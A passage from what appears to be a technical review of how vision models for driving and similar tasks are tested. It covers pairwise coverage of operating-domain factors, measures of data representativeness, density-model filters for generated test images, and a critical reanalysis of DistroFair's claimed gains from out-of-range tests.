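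The researchers also drew tests at random to imitate unplanned driving. With 21 random tests they missed about 28.5 pairs, with 50 they missed about 3.2, and with 100 they usually missed none. These results probably overstate how well unplanned driving covers the pairs, because the random draws gave rare conditions the same chance as common ones. If one real photograph in a thousand shows an icy road at night, a random set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none.

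Gladisch and colleagues then measured two real driving datasets, Cityscapes and Audi's A2D2. Cityscapes lacks detailed records of its scenes, so they used its segmentation labels and treated each class as a factor with two values, present or absent. Its 34 classes make 561 pairs, each with four combinations (both present, both absent, only the first present, or only the second present).

| Images | Number | Pairs required | Covered |
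|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

A2D2 is a real dataset that contains every individual value but not every pair of values. All 38 of its classes occur, but 101 of its 703 pairs of classes lack one combination.

The Cityscapes coverage figure depends heavily on which labels are listed. Three labels never change in the training images. The camera car's bodywork and an unlabelled margin appear in every image, and the licence-plate label appears in none. A label that never changes misses two combinations with each label that does, and three with each other constant label. These account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without the three labels coverage would be about 98%. PICT calculated that four more images would complete the training set's coverage, but most of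 its suggestions included a scene without the camera car's bodywork, which is not really a gap in street conditions. The absence of tunnels from the validation images is a more useful finding.

Labelling only presence or absence is also crude. An image with one person and an image with forty both count as "person present", and the labels don't record orientation. Gladisch and colleagues did not run a detector on the images, so their study shows how to find and fill gaps but not whether filling them uncovers failures.

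They also measured how many extra tests a forgotten factor requires. A model of roads and lanes had 15 factors and 1.8 trillion combinations, but PICT covered its 6,604 pairs with 420 tests. The researchers then added road friction, with four levels. Because the existing tests all assumed normal friction, PICT needed 63 new ones. When the researchers instead assigned random friction levels to the old tests, these covered every pair in nine of ten trials and missed only one pair in the other. Varying conditions that nobody has listed yet can therefore reduce the number of tests needed later, and it takes little effort, at least in a simulator.

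### Completeness and representativeness

Pair coverage does not measure proportions. A test set may include every pair but show snow in half its images, even if snow is rare in the operating domain. Aviation engineers treat completeness and representativeness as separate requirements. Data are complete if they contain every required combination, and representative if values occur in the proportions the domain prescribes.

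EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for both in its guidance on machine learning but doesn't specify how to measure them. Two papers from the German Aerospace Center propose ways to do so. Their examples concern collision avoidance, in which a neural network receives numbers such as relative altitude, not images. The examples show how the measurements work, but they aren't evidence about object detectors.

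Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, deal with completeness. Engineers following their method

1. merge related factors, such as the type and intensity of precipitation;
2. work out which factors depend on one another, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only appears in data;
3. remove combinations that are impossible or harmless;
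4. divide each factor into bins, with finer bins where small differences affect safety;
5. list the combinations without data and create tests for them.

The method requires covering every remaining full combination, not just every pair. In the case study, a network called VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend. Its five inputs made 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced these to 192,000 by using one bin each for the other aircraft's climb rate, which stayed at zero in their scenarios, and the previous advice.

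Next, they removed altitude gaps too large to close in the time left. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs or descends about 533 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left, only gaps up to about 633 feet could shrink to the 100-foot danger threshold. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations. The existing simulation data, 1.97 million rows, covered 2,001 of them, or 2.6%.

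The reduction may discard safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues maintain that it doesn't. Two aircraft moving apart are safe only if the network doesn't output an instruction for one to turn back towards the other, and the reduced list has no test for that mistake.

In a companion paper on representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, first choose a target distribution for each factor. They take it from real data where possible, then from simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order. They compare the target proportions P with the observed proportions Q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

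D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The measure is zero when the proportions are identical. An empty bin would make it infinite, so the researchers treat an empty bin as if it held a millionth of the data. They call a result below 0.05 excellent and one of 0.5 or more a failure.

For relative altitude, the data filled almost 90% of the bins, but D was 1.04. Most observations lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. This mismatch may come from the target rather than the data, since the target was an expert assumption and the researchers accept that real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences.

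The other measure, Cramér's V, was 0.17 for the same data, which counts as "good". By the published formula, a value that low means moving less than 9% of the data would reproduce the target. That is hard to reconcile with such tight clustering, so the better rating is doubtful.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence would still help the street team. In the earlier invented comparison, the test set without crowded images scored better on the Jensen–Shannon divergence than the set that had every kind of image in the wrong proportions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence reverses this ranking, with 0.49 for the set without crowds and 0.09 for the other. But the 0.49 depends heavily on the value substituted for the empty bin. Raising that value from a millionth to a thousandth lowers the result to about 0.15.

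### An operating domain with probabilities

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) argues that combinatorial selection is the wrong basis for testing AI systems because it ignores how often each scene occurs. Its example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs.

| Test images | Cats | Dogs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 900 | 100 | 94% |
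| Second tester | 100 | 900 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 571 | 429 | 90.7% |

Both testers covered both classes and measured correctly, but neither figure matches what a German customer would experience. A detector's miss rate would have the same problem if one team tested mainly by day and another mainly at night.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to describe the domain with a probability for every combination of bins. There are too many combinations to write these probabilities by hand, so the modeller specifies how often each value of each factor occurs and roughly describes dependencies, such as lower temperatures in winter. Algorithms then fill in the joint probabilities. A count field gives the number of objects of each type and has its own distribution, so the modeller can specify that crowds are rare. The tester draws tests from the resulting model or uses it to reweight results from an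 existing test set.

The model also tells the tester when to stop. To estimate a miss rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, Wiesbrock's simplest formula requires

n ≥ (1.96/d)² × p

tests. A miss rate of 1%, to within 0.2 percentage points, takes about 9,600. For a detector that should miss only one person in a million on railway tracks, measuring the rate to within half of that takes about 15 million, which explains why Wiesbrock recommends simulation.

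Sampling by frequency neglects the scenes that worry safety engineers most. If a person lies in the road in one scene out of 10,000, a representative set of 1,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of including one. Wiesbrock recognises a version of this problem. He imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It meets this target on average but misses people with dark skin at twice the allowed rate. He proposes testing each group separately, with all other factors in their natural proportions.

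Wiesbrock's reweighting therefore conflicts with pair coverage less than it first appears to. The team can fill every required cell, measure the error rate in each, and weight the rates by how often the cells occur. In fact, the reweighting needs data for every combination that matters. Wiesbrock refers to earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did better than combinatorial selection, but the new report only models tracks, signals and weather for driverless trains and leaves a thorough trial on an AI system for later.

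### Objections and replies

People choose the bins, and they can choose ones that make coverage easier to reach. If the street team merges its eight orientations into four, the required pairs drop from 218 to 150 and the minimum number of tests from 80 to 40, with no new photographs. Defenders reply that written bins are at least open to challenge. Stefani and colleagues fix the number of bins before measuring coverage and rule out changing it to pass. Wiesbrock would keep splitting bins until a system is about equally likely to fail anywhere inside one, though he admits this is hardly possible to do systematically. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) defines the conditions from data, which leaves less to personal judgement. But boundaries drawn from existing data may have the same gaps as the data, which the written description was meant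 to avoid.

Factors that nobody lists stay untested, even though measured coverage can be very high. Sahu and Carlan measured pair coverage of RailSem19, a railway dataset, and found 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%. The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, a track-segmentation model's mean IoU fell from 57.7% to 43.9%, though some of that drop may come from how they simulated the fog. A team can add a factor once it knows about it, as Gladisch and colleagues did with friction, but someone has to notice the factor first. Mütze and colleagues found that an object's position in the image strongly affected detection, and the street team's four factors don't include position.

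*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* raises a more basic difficulty: developers often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the domain. An incomplete list of conditions can still expose gaps in the test data for the conditions it includes, but it can't support a claim that there are no other gaps.

Pair coverage can also miss failures that need three or more conditions at once. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* describes an error, from a study of recalled medical devices, that appeared only with a particular combination of four settings. In the street team's example, 80 tests contain 80 of the 960 four-factor combinations, so they have a one-in-twelve chance of including the one combination that triggers such a failure. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies of spacecraft and medical software in which many errors depended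 on only one or two factors, but those studies concern ordinary programs, and a neural network that responds to thousands of pixels together may behave differently. The team could cover triples, which would take at least 320 tests. Dola's approach instead counts combinations of features that a generative model has learned. Experiments would be needed to determine whether higher coverage of either kind predicts more detector failures.

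Finally, a cell counts as covered after a single image, but a detector that misses 30% of the objects in a cell still has a 70% chance of passing one test there. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge this weakness, and Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. The remedy is to require a minimum number of tests per cell, which takes many more tests. To be 95% confident that a cell's miss rate is below 5%, the team needs 59 random tests from that cell without a miss, or 4,720 for all 80 pairs of orientation and class. The basic set of 80 tests is more informative about single values, since each size appears in at least 26 of them. Even so, 26 tests without a miss would only show, with the same confidence, that the miss rate for small objects is below about 11%, assuming the tests are a fair sample of small objects.

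## Keeping tests within the learned data distribution

If a detector fails on a scene that could never occur, its developer has nothing to fix. Someone still has to examine the picture, and if most of the reported failures involve such scenes, the team may stop using the testing tool. Impossible scenes also use up testing time. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can give a team false confidence, because flaws that real scenes would reveal go undetected.

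Ordinary programs avoid the problem by checking their input. A square-root function, for example, raises an error when given a negative number. A neural network usually has no such check. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a classifier of animal pictures will name an animal even if the picture shows a car. The tester therefore has to reject such inputs. Supporters of this view propose fitting a statistical model to the existing data and using it to filter or generate tests.

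### How a density model scores an image

A density model estimates how likely an image is, given the images in its training data. The usual choice here is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent coordinates, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes each coordinate towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A trained VAE rebuilds images well only if they resemble its training data.

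Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a VAE whose decoder predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. An image's score is the probability of its pixels under those predictions. If the predictions are normal distributions, a pixel z standard deviations from its predicted mean lowers the logarithm of the score by z²/2. For example, if the decoder predicts a mean brightness of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a pixel of 0.2 lowers the logarithm by 0.5 and a pixel of 0.8 lowers it by 24.5. A few badly predicted pixels can therefore lower the score more than hundreds of well-predicted ones.

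The tester then needs a threshold below which to reject images. Dola and colleagues scored ordinary test images together with images from an unrelated dataset and chose the threshold that best separated the two. For MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, the unrelated images showed clothing. For SVHN, which contains colour crops of house numbers, they showed animals and vehicles. The resulting filters misclassified only a few per cent of these images. But a digit is easy to tell from a shirt, and a generated test is more often a flawed digit, so this method doesn't show where to set the threshold for generated tests.

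SelfOracle, another VAE filter, needs no unrelated images. It fits a curve to the VAE's errors on its own training images, and the tester decides what share of ordinary images to reject.

Some density models give higher scores to unfamiliar kinds of images than to images like their training data. Dola and colleagues cite earlier work in which a VAE trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher scores to house numbers. They chose MNIST and SVHN partly because models of those datasets don't have this problem. A team using street photographs would have to check whether its model does.

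### How many generated tests the filter rejects

Dola and colleagues applied their VAE filter to three test generators. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers part of an image, DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepConcolic searches systematically for small changes that activate particular neurons. They ran the generators on eight image classifiers, four for each of two datasets. On average, the filter classified 42% of the generated images as invalid.

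The share of images the VAE rejected ranged from under 1% to 100%. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic. For the MNIST classifiers, it rejected over 90% of DeepXplore's images with a patch over part of the digit, but under 1% of those with blacked-out squares. The share also depended on the density model. Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a model that outputs a probability density directly, and PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images. The VAE had rejected between 36% and 46% of them for three of the classifiers and under 1% for the fourth.

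The 42% figure is weak evidence about the out-of-range tests in this report. All three generators alter pixels but leave the number, orientation, size and class of the objects unchanged. A tool that changes those properties, such as DistroFair, could produce a much higher or lower share of invalid images.

Invalid images also inflated coverage. Some generators try to maximise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. For the smallest MNIST classifier, DeepXplore's valid tests covered 38.5% of the neurons, and adding its invalid tests raised this to 55.8%. Across eight classifiers, three generators and four coverage measures, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This overstates the effect because DeepConcolic produced no valid tests, so its invalid tests could not cover less. Without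 its 32 comparisons, the share was just under 60%.

Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective to search for images that were both likely and misclassified. This version found 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. They used the same VAE to guide the search and to judge the results, so the gain may be smaller by any other standard of validity.

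### Counting combinations of learned features

A filter removes tests but doesn't show which ones are missing. For this, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, propose a measure of the same name, IDC. It applies t-way coverage to latent coordinates instead of factors that engineers have written down:

1. A filter removes images unlike the training data.
2. The encoder converts each remaining image into latent coordinates.
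3. IDC discards coordinates that barely change from image to image and so carry almost no information.
4. It divides each remaining coordinate into bins that are equally likely under the bell curve.
5. It counts the combinations of bins that the tests contain and divides by the number of combinations that are likely enough to require.

In one example, four test images come from dSprites, a dataset in which each image shows a single white shape on black. The filter removes one of them, which is entirely black. Five of the VAE's ten coordinates carry information, and dividing each into four bins gives 20 single values to cover. The three remaining images contain 11 of these, so coverage is 55%. The decoder can then generate new images from the missing values, and two are enough to cover them all.

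With IDC, engineers don't have to think of every factor themselves, but the learned coordinates have no names. One coordinate may mix size with position, or orientation may be spread across several. A missing combination of coordinate values is therefore less useful to a photographer taking new test pictures than a description such as "no bus from behind".

Dola and colleagues tested whether the coordinates capture real variation using dSprites, where the shape, size, orientation and position of every object are known. They compared adding images with a new value, such as an unseen size, to adding at least about nine times as many images with only existing values. The smaller but more varied addition raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. In one case, adding about 12,000 images of a new size raised median coverage from 61% to 71%, while adding about 221,000 images of existing sizes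 raised it only to 63%.

The effect held for shape, size and position but not for orientation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so many nominally new orientations looked no different. The experiment did not test object counts, since every image contains one shape.

The other main result is a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images on MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). But the researchers built each set of tests by adding images to the previous one, so coverage and the number of misclassified images could never fall. This almost guaranteed a rank correlation near 1. A better experiment would compare sets of equal size.

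Resolution would also be a problem if IDC were applied to street scenes. To save time, Dola and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels for the VAE. If a 1920 × 1080 street photograph were shrunk that far, each pixel would cover about 60 × 34 original pixels. A distant pedestrian would nearly vanish, and the VAE could hardly distinguish four people from five.

### Generating rare images with CIT4DNN

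Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) used the measure to build an image generator, CIT4DNN. It chooses combinations of bins that cover every required triple, picks a point in each combination, and uses the decoder to turn the points into images. The tester can generate rare images by restricting the points to a band of probability density.

The band is a range of distances from the origin of the latent space. For example, with two coordinates, the outer part of the band between 97% and 99% runs from 2.90 to 3.26. The point (−0.2, 3.0) falls in this range because its distance is √(0.04 + 9) = 3.01, even though its first coordinate is ordinary. With more coordinates, points very close to the origin are rare too, because few images are average in every respect.

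CIT4DNN is much faster than drawing points at random and keeping the rare ones. For the rarest MNIST band, random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour and covered 88% of the triples. CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,000 images in 74 seconds.

Dola and colleagues then compared the fault rates on rare and common images. They trained two networks for each dataset and counted a fault when the two disagreed. Steering and heading angles counted as disagreeing only if they had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range. The percentages below are the number of faults divided by the number of tests.

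| Dataset | Task | Faults, common 99% | Faults, rarest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | Aircraft heading on a runway | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity | Steering angle in simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Rare images produced more faults in four of the five datasets, but the increase was large only for MNIST. Udacity, the dataset closest to street scenes, showed no increase. Some of the faults may come from ambiguous images. If the decoder produces something halfway between a 4 and a 9, two good networks can disagree without either having a defect. Dola and colleagues measured how realistic the common images were, but did not repeat those measurements for the rarest band.

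That band contains about one image in 10,000. If the coordinates follow the bell curves exactly, only about six of MNIST's 60,000 training images fall inside it, and about one of Udacity's 9,800. Support for these images therefore comes largely from the assumed shape of the distribution. Dola and colleagues expect that going too far into the tails will produce images unlike the training data, and they leave the question of how far is safe to later work.

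The IDC and CIT4DNN experiments did not include an object detector or any task that requires finding several objects, and the 2021 study used only classifiers. The results may carry over to detectors, but a street scene can vary in many more ways than a centred digit.

### Rare scenes and unsupported scenes

Pictures of four people are rare among the street team's 300 photographs, and pictures of five are unsupported, meaning the data contain none. Yet the street camera could record five people together every day. A density model fitted to the photographs can detect that a picture of twelve people is unusual, but it cannot determine whether crowds are impossible or just missing from the data.

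The dispute is partly about what "valid" means. Dola and colleagues define a valid input as one that follows the training distribution, so a crowd of twelve pedestrians outside that distribution is invalid by definition. Riccio and Tonella would accept the crowd, because they count an input as valid if people who know the subject can confidently label it, and anyone can recognise twelve pedestrians. The definition matters in practice because a filter that rejects the crowd may remove the only test that would have shown the detector drawing one box around several children.

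One reply is that nobody should expect a detector to handle scenes unlike its training data. Dola and colleagues suggest running the filter before the network in deployment, so that the system returns an error for unfamiliar images. The team could then test the network only on familiar images and test the filter on a wider range. This might suit a pedestrian-counting camera, which can report that a crossing is too crowded to count, but a driver-assistance system has to keep detecting people when a school class steps into the road.

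A second reply is to fit the density model to broader data. A VAE needs no labels, so the street team isn't limited to its 300 labelled photographs. A camera that saves one image a minute collects 10,080 in a week, and a model fitted to those images would cover any crowds that passed. Tests could then go beyond the test set's observed range while staying within the model's distribution, which would remove much of the conflict. Events that didn't happen that week, such as someone lying in the road, would still fall outside that distribution.

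### How often filters agree with people

Broader data can also make a filter too permissive. Riccio and Tonella found this when they compared two VAE filters, Dola and colleagues' 2021 method and SelfOracle, with the judgement of 220 people. The images came from five generators, and all had fooled a classifier. Two people judged each image, and the researchers kept only the images on which both agreed. The first two columns of figures below show how often each filter matched the people's judgement, averaged over generators. The last column shows the score a filter would get by accepting every image.

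| Dataset | Dola and colleagues' filter | SelfOracle | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Riccio and Tonella describe the overall agreement of 78% as good, but neither filter did better than accepting every image would have, because people accepted most of them. Of the 95 images that both human assessors rejected across the three datasets, Dola and colleagues' filter rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29.

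All the images that SelfOracle correctly rejected, and 30 of the 40 that the other filter correctly rejected, were house numbers that the DeepJanus generator had redrawn in black and white. The filters rejected almost every image in that group, including 46 that people could read. A density model fitted to scenes of up to four people could likewise reject realistic crowds, because its training images contain none.

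Both filters made the opposite error on ImageNet, accepting every generated image, including some in which people saw no real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that the VAE had learned so many low-level features from ImageNet that it could rebuild almost anything. A VAE fitted to millions of street scenes might likewise accept both a realistic crowd and people hovering above the rooftops, since the clothing, brick and sky would all resemble its training data.

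An image can also be valid but have the wrong label. People recognised 90% of the house-number images from a generator called SINVAD, but only 9% of the recognisable ones still showed the intended digit. The classifier had often read the image correctly and was marked wrong only because the label still gave the intended digit. A density filter can't correct labels, so a team that generates images of crowds would still have to count the people in them.

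An alternative is to have people judge every image, but this takes a lot of labour, and people disagree. Rajan and colleagues had people rate DistroFair's images. Ghobari and colleagues had two trained labellers judge photographs of power-grid equipment that a diffusion model had edited to add rain, fog or snow. The labellers disagreed on about 13% of the images, which the researchers discarded. The labellers weren't qualified to judge whether an edit had hidden or added a defect, so experts checked the remaining images for this.

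Ghobari and colleagues' own method, HiL-TV, uses human judgment only for doubtful cases. It compares each edited image with its original on 13 measures, including differences in pixels, texture and the output of a segmentation model. A classifier uses these measures to predict whether the edit is valid. When its confidence is too low, a person labels some of the doubtful images, and the classifier retrains on those labels.

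| Images | Labelled by people | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power-grid photographs | 19.5% | 96% |
| Power-grid photographs | 43.0% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% |

Overall accuracy includes the images that people labelled, which count as correct. In the third row, the automatic labels alone were right about 92% of the time. That is much better than accepting every image, which would be right for 81% of the CIFAR-10 images and 54% of the power-grid photographs. With the same amount of labelling, HiL-TV did better than a filter based only on a VAE's error.

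The street team could adapt this approach by labelling a few hundred of its own pasted crowds. The classifier would then learn from examples that label large changes in the number of people as acceptable and floating people as unacceptable. However, Ghobari and colleagues tested changes in weather, brightness, contrast and compression, so their accuracy figures may not hold for added people. Measures computed over a whole image could also miss a small pedestrian whose feet don't touch the ground.

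## Do out-of-range tests find more failures than in-range tests?

Out-of-range tests are worth the extra preparation only if they reveal failures that in-range tests would miss. DistroFair compares the two kinds of test directly, but on cloud recognition services rather than detectors that draw boxes.

### Failure rates by type of edit

Rajan and colleagues edited 300 COCO and 315 Cityscapes photographs and ran the object detection services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon on the edited images. Their total of 56,544 test images is the sum over the three services, so it counts some pictures three times. According to the ground-truth oracle, the services made errors on 11,829 of these images (20.9%). The error rate was 39% for Microsoft, 13% for Google and 8% for Amazon. For a single service, dataset and edit, it ranged from 0.7% (Amazon, rotated objects in Cityscapes) to 53.5% (Microsoft, rotated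 objects in COCO). A team can therefore learn little from the 21% average about the error rate to expect from its own detector.

Adding up the results for each type of edit gives these rates:

| Edit | Images | With errors | Out of range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 41,193 | 21% | always |
| Rotation | 11,775 | 17% | always |
| Deletion | 3,576 | 32% | often not |

Deletion had the highest failure rate, even though it often left the image in range. This is hard to explain if leaving the range is the main cause of errors. But the edits also differ in how much of the image they change. Deleting every car from a busy street may require repainting much of the image, while a rotation affects only one object.

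### Classes flagged with and without editing

DistroFair flagged 103 classes for above-average error rates, while Rajan and colleagues flagged 79 using only the unedited photographs. Fifty-two classes were on both lists. Rajan and colleagues conclude that a developer who used only the unedited photographs would miss 51 of the 130 classes flagged in total.

However, the 103 classes combine the results of both oracles. The ground-truth oracle flagged 76 of them, and the metamorphic oracle added 27. The researchers used only ground truth for the unedited photographs, so the fairer comparison is 76 classes with editing against 79 without it.

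The two lists also use different criteria. The researchers flagged a class on unedited photographs if the service's accuracy on it was below average, and on edited images if the edits added more errors than average. If a service never detects bicycles, its accuracy on them is zero, so bicycles are flagged on the unedited photographs. But an edit can't make the service lose a bicycle it never found, so bicycles may not appear on DistroFair's list. Some difference between the lists is therefore inevitable, and it isn't evidence that the extra classes fail because a scene is out of range.

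The lists also differ by chance, because small changes in the sample can affect which classes exceed the mean. A team could split its unedited photographs into random halves and make a list from each. If those lists differ almost as much as the edited and unedited lists do, the team has learned little from editing.

### The 2.3-fold gain

Rajan and colleagues also compared out-of-range insertions with in-range insertions, a comparison closer to what the street team needs. They used the metamorphic oracle and reported exclusion errors (lost objects) separately from inclusion errors (gained objects). Exclusion errors occurred in 12.5% of out-of-range images and 5.4% of in-range images, which is the basis for the claim that DistroFair is up to 2.3 times as effective as in-range testing.

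| Service | Exclusion, in range | Exclusion, out of range | Inclusion, in range | Inclusion, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2% | 17.4% | 11.0% | 16.1% |
| Microsoft | 15.7% | 15.1% | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Amazon | 1.0% | 3.1% | 11.9% | 3.9% |
| All images together | 5.4% | 12.5% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Each service weighted equally | 6.3% | 11.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

The last row weights the services equally because the totals mix them in different proportions. Amazon's service, which had the lowest exclusion rates, processed 40% of the in-range images but only 28% of the out-of-range ones. Equal weighting reduces the increase in exclusion errors from 2.3-fold to 1.9-fold and almost eliminates the increase in inclusion errors. Google's service accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining increase in exclusion errors. For Microsoft's service, out-of-range insertions caused slightly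 fewer exclusion errors than in-range ones.

Even Google's increase may come partly from how the researchers counted failures. An image counts as a failure only if it has an error in a flagged class. Suppose a service makes errors on cars in 300 of 3,000 edited images. If its error rate on cars goes from just below the mean to just above it, cars become a flagged class and all 300 images count as failures. The overall failure rate then rises by up to ten percentage points, although the service has hardly changed. For Google's exclusion errors, 13 classes were flagged in range and 25 out of range, so more kinds of error counted in the out-of-range group.

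Amazon's results show how unstable these rates can be. Inclusion errors occurred in 3.9% of its images in the first round of out-of-range insertions, the only round used in the comparison, but in 34.6% over all five rounds. Random placement of the objects is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A more likely cause is that the researchers excluded rare classes from the five-round analysis but not from the comparison, which would change the mean and therefore which classes they flagged. If 34.6% is the better figure, Amazon's inclusion errors nearly tripled out of range instead of falling by two-thirds.

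Rajan and colleagues support the comparison with a Mann–Whitney test, which gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. This test pairs every image in one group with every image in the other and counts the pairs in which the first image has the higher error rate. With 3,372 in-range and 8,244 out-of-range images, the count can't exceed 27.8 million. The paper reports 86.3 million, so the test must have included other images. The p-value also assumes that the images are independent, but they all come from the same 615 photographs.

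### The effect of pasting more objects

Out-of-range edits usually paste more objects into a photograph than in-range edits do, and this alone could produce a gain as large as the one Rajan and colleagues found.

Suppose every pasted object has the same chance of making a service lose something, whether the final count is in range or not. If the in-range images contained an average of two pasted objects, their 5.4% failure rate would imply a chance of about 2.7% per object. Five pasted objects would then cause failures in

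1 − (1 − 0.027)^5 ≈ 13%

of images, which is slightly more than the observed 12.5%. The figures of two and five are assumptions, but they aren't extreme ones for a tool that adds people until it passes a maximum.

The groups probably also differ in what the tool pasted. If a cluster of photographs contains no cats, every cat inserted into it is out of range. The in-range group will therefore contain more people and cars, which are common in the photographs. Adding a cat beside a car may affect a service's output differently than adding another car.

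The street team could avoid both problems by pasting the same number of objects into both versions of a photograph. Its observed maximum is four people, so it could start with a photograph of three. It could paste in two people to make the out-of-range version, and one person and a litter bin of similar size at the same spots to make the in-range version. Other photographs must contain litter bins, or the bin would itself be out of range. If the detector loses the traffic light more often in the versions with five people, extra pasting can't be the reason.

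The team's 300 photographs are enough to detect a large difference. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, distinguishing failure rates of 5.4% and 12.5% takes about 250 images per group, provided that each image in a group comes from a different photograph. Distinguishing the overall inclusion rates, 14.9% and 16.9%, takes about 5,600 per group.

### Ratings of realism

Matching the number of pasted objects doesn't show how many of the failures come from editing artefacts. Rajan and colleagues partly addressed this by asking 105 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how realistic 30 edited images and their originals looked, on a scale from 0 to 10. To exclude careless answers, they kept only the responses of the 81 people who had correctly counted the vehicles in at least three of five chosen images.

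| Images | Realism | Likelihood of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 7.89 | 8.11 |
| All edited images | 6.35 | 6.71 |
| Deletions | 7.21 | 7.48 |
| Rotations | 6.57 | 6.88 |
| Insertions | 5.26 | 5.78 |

Rajan and colleagues describe the edited images as 80% as realistic as real ones. But their comparison of in-range and out-of-range tests used only images with inserted objects, which scored 67% as high as the originals for realism. They say current tools can't blend inserted objects perfectly, for instance because the lighting may not match.

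Images that had caused errors were rated about as realistic as the edited images overall, averaging 6.23 against 6.35. This comparison has little value because 24 of the 30 edited images had caused errors and are therefore in both groups. The six images without errors averaged about 6.8, but six images are too few to show whether realism is related to errors.

The researchers then rated the same pictures with CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure that compares an image with two opposite prompts, here "Realistic photo" and "Unrealistic photo". The originals averaged 0.695 and the edited images 0.696. People had rated the edited images clearly lower, so CLIP-IQA probably doesn't respond to the flaws they noticed, and its nearly identical scores are weak evidence that the edits were harmless.

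Deletions looked more realistic than the other edits but had the highest failure rate, which is some evidence that visible flaws were not the main cause of the errors. But a network may also react to traces in the pixels that people don't notice, and ratings of realism can't reveal those.

### Accuracy on objects that the edits left alone

Another experiment measured accuracy on the classes that DistroFair had not edited. In Cityscapes, average accuracy fell from 0.431 on the original photographs to 0.321 on the edited ones. In COCO, it fell from 0.487 to 0.459. These figures cover only edited images that had caused errors, so a drop was likely.

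Suppose an edit makes a service lose an object in 100 of 1,000 images and find an extra one in another 100. Average accuracy over the 1,000 images doesn't change, but researchers who look only at the 100 images where the service lost an object will find a drop. Averaging over all the edited images would avoid this bias.

Amazon's accuracy on COCO rose slightly, from 0.649 to 0.658, despite the selection. Rajan and colleagues suggest that artefacts and objects hidden by insertions may have contributed to the drops elsewhere. They mainly defend their result by comparing it with in-range insertions, since both groups contain pasted objects with similar flaws. This is sound in principle, but requires both groups to contain the same number of pasted objects.

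### Removing an object and pasting it back

A more direct control is to edit the picture without changing the scene. The team cuts out a person, fills the hole, and pastes the same person back in the same place. The number of objects and their orientations, sizes and classes stay the same, so any new failure comes from the editing. DistroFair's rotation tool already performs these steps, so the team could use it with the angle set to zero.

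Suppose the detector loses the traffic light in 4% of these control images and in 12% of images with one added person. Editing alone might then explain about a third of the failures in the images with an added person, and the person might explain the rest. The team would still need to check that the person isn't blocking the light.

The control is imperfect because a person pasted back into the same photograph still matches its lighting and sharpness. A stricter version replaces the person with someone of similar size and posture from another photograph. This keeps the count at four but adds the mismatched lighting and edges that come with pasting in a fifth person.

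### Checking the edits with an independent detector

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) faced the same objection about artefacts in *ReactBench-AD*. They tested driving models, which take camera images and produce a planned path instead of boxes. They rendered pedestrians and stationary cars from 3D models and inserted them into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path. Most of the plans from the six models led to a collision.

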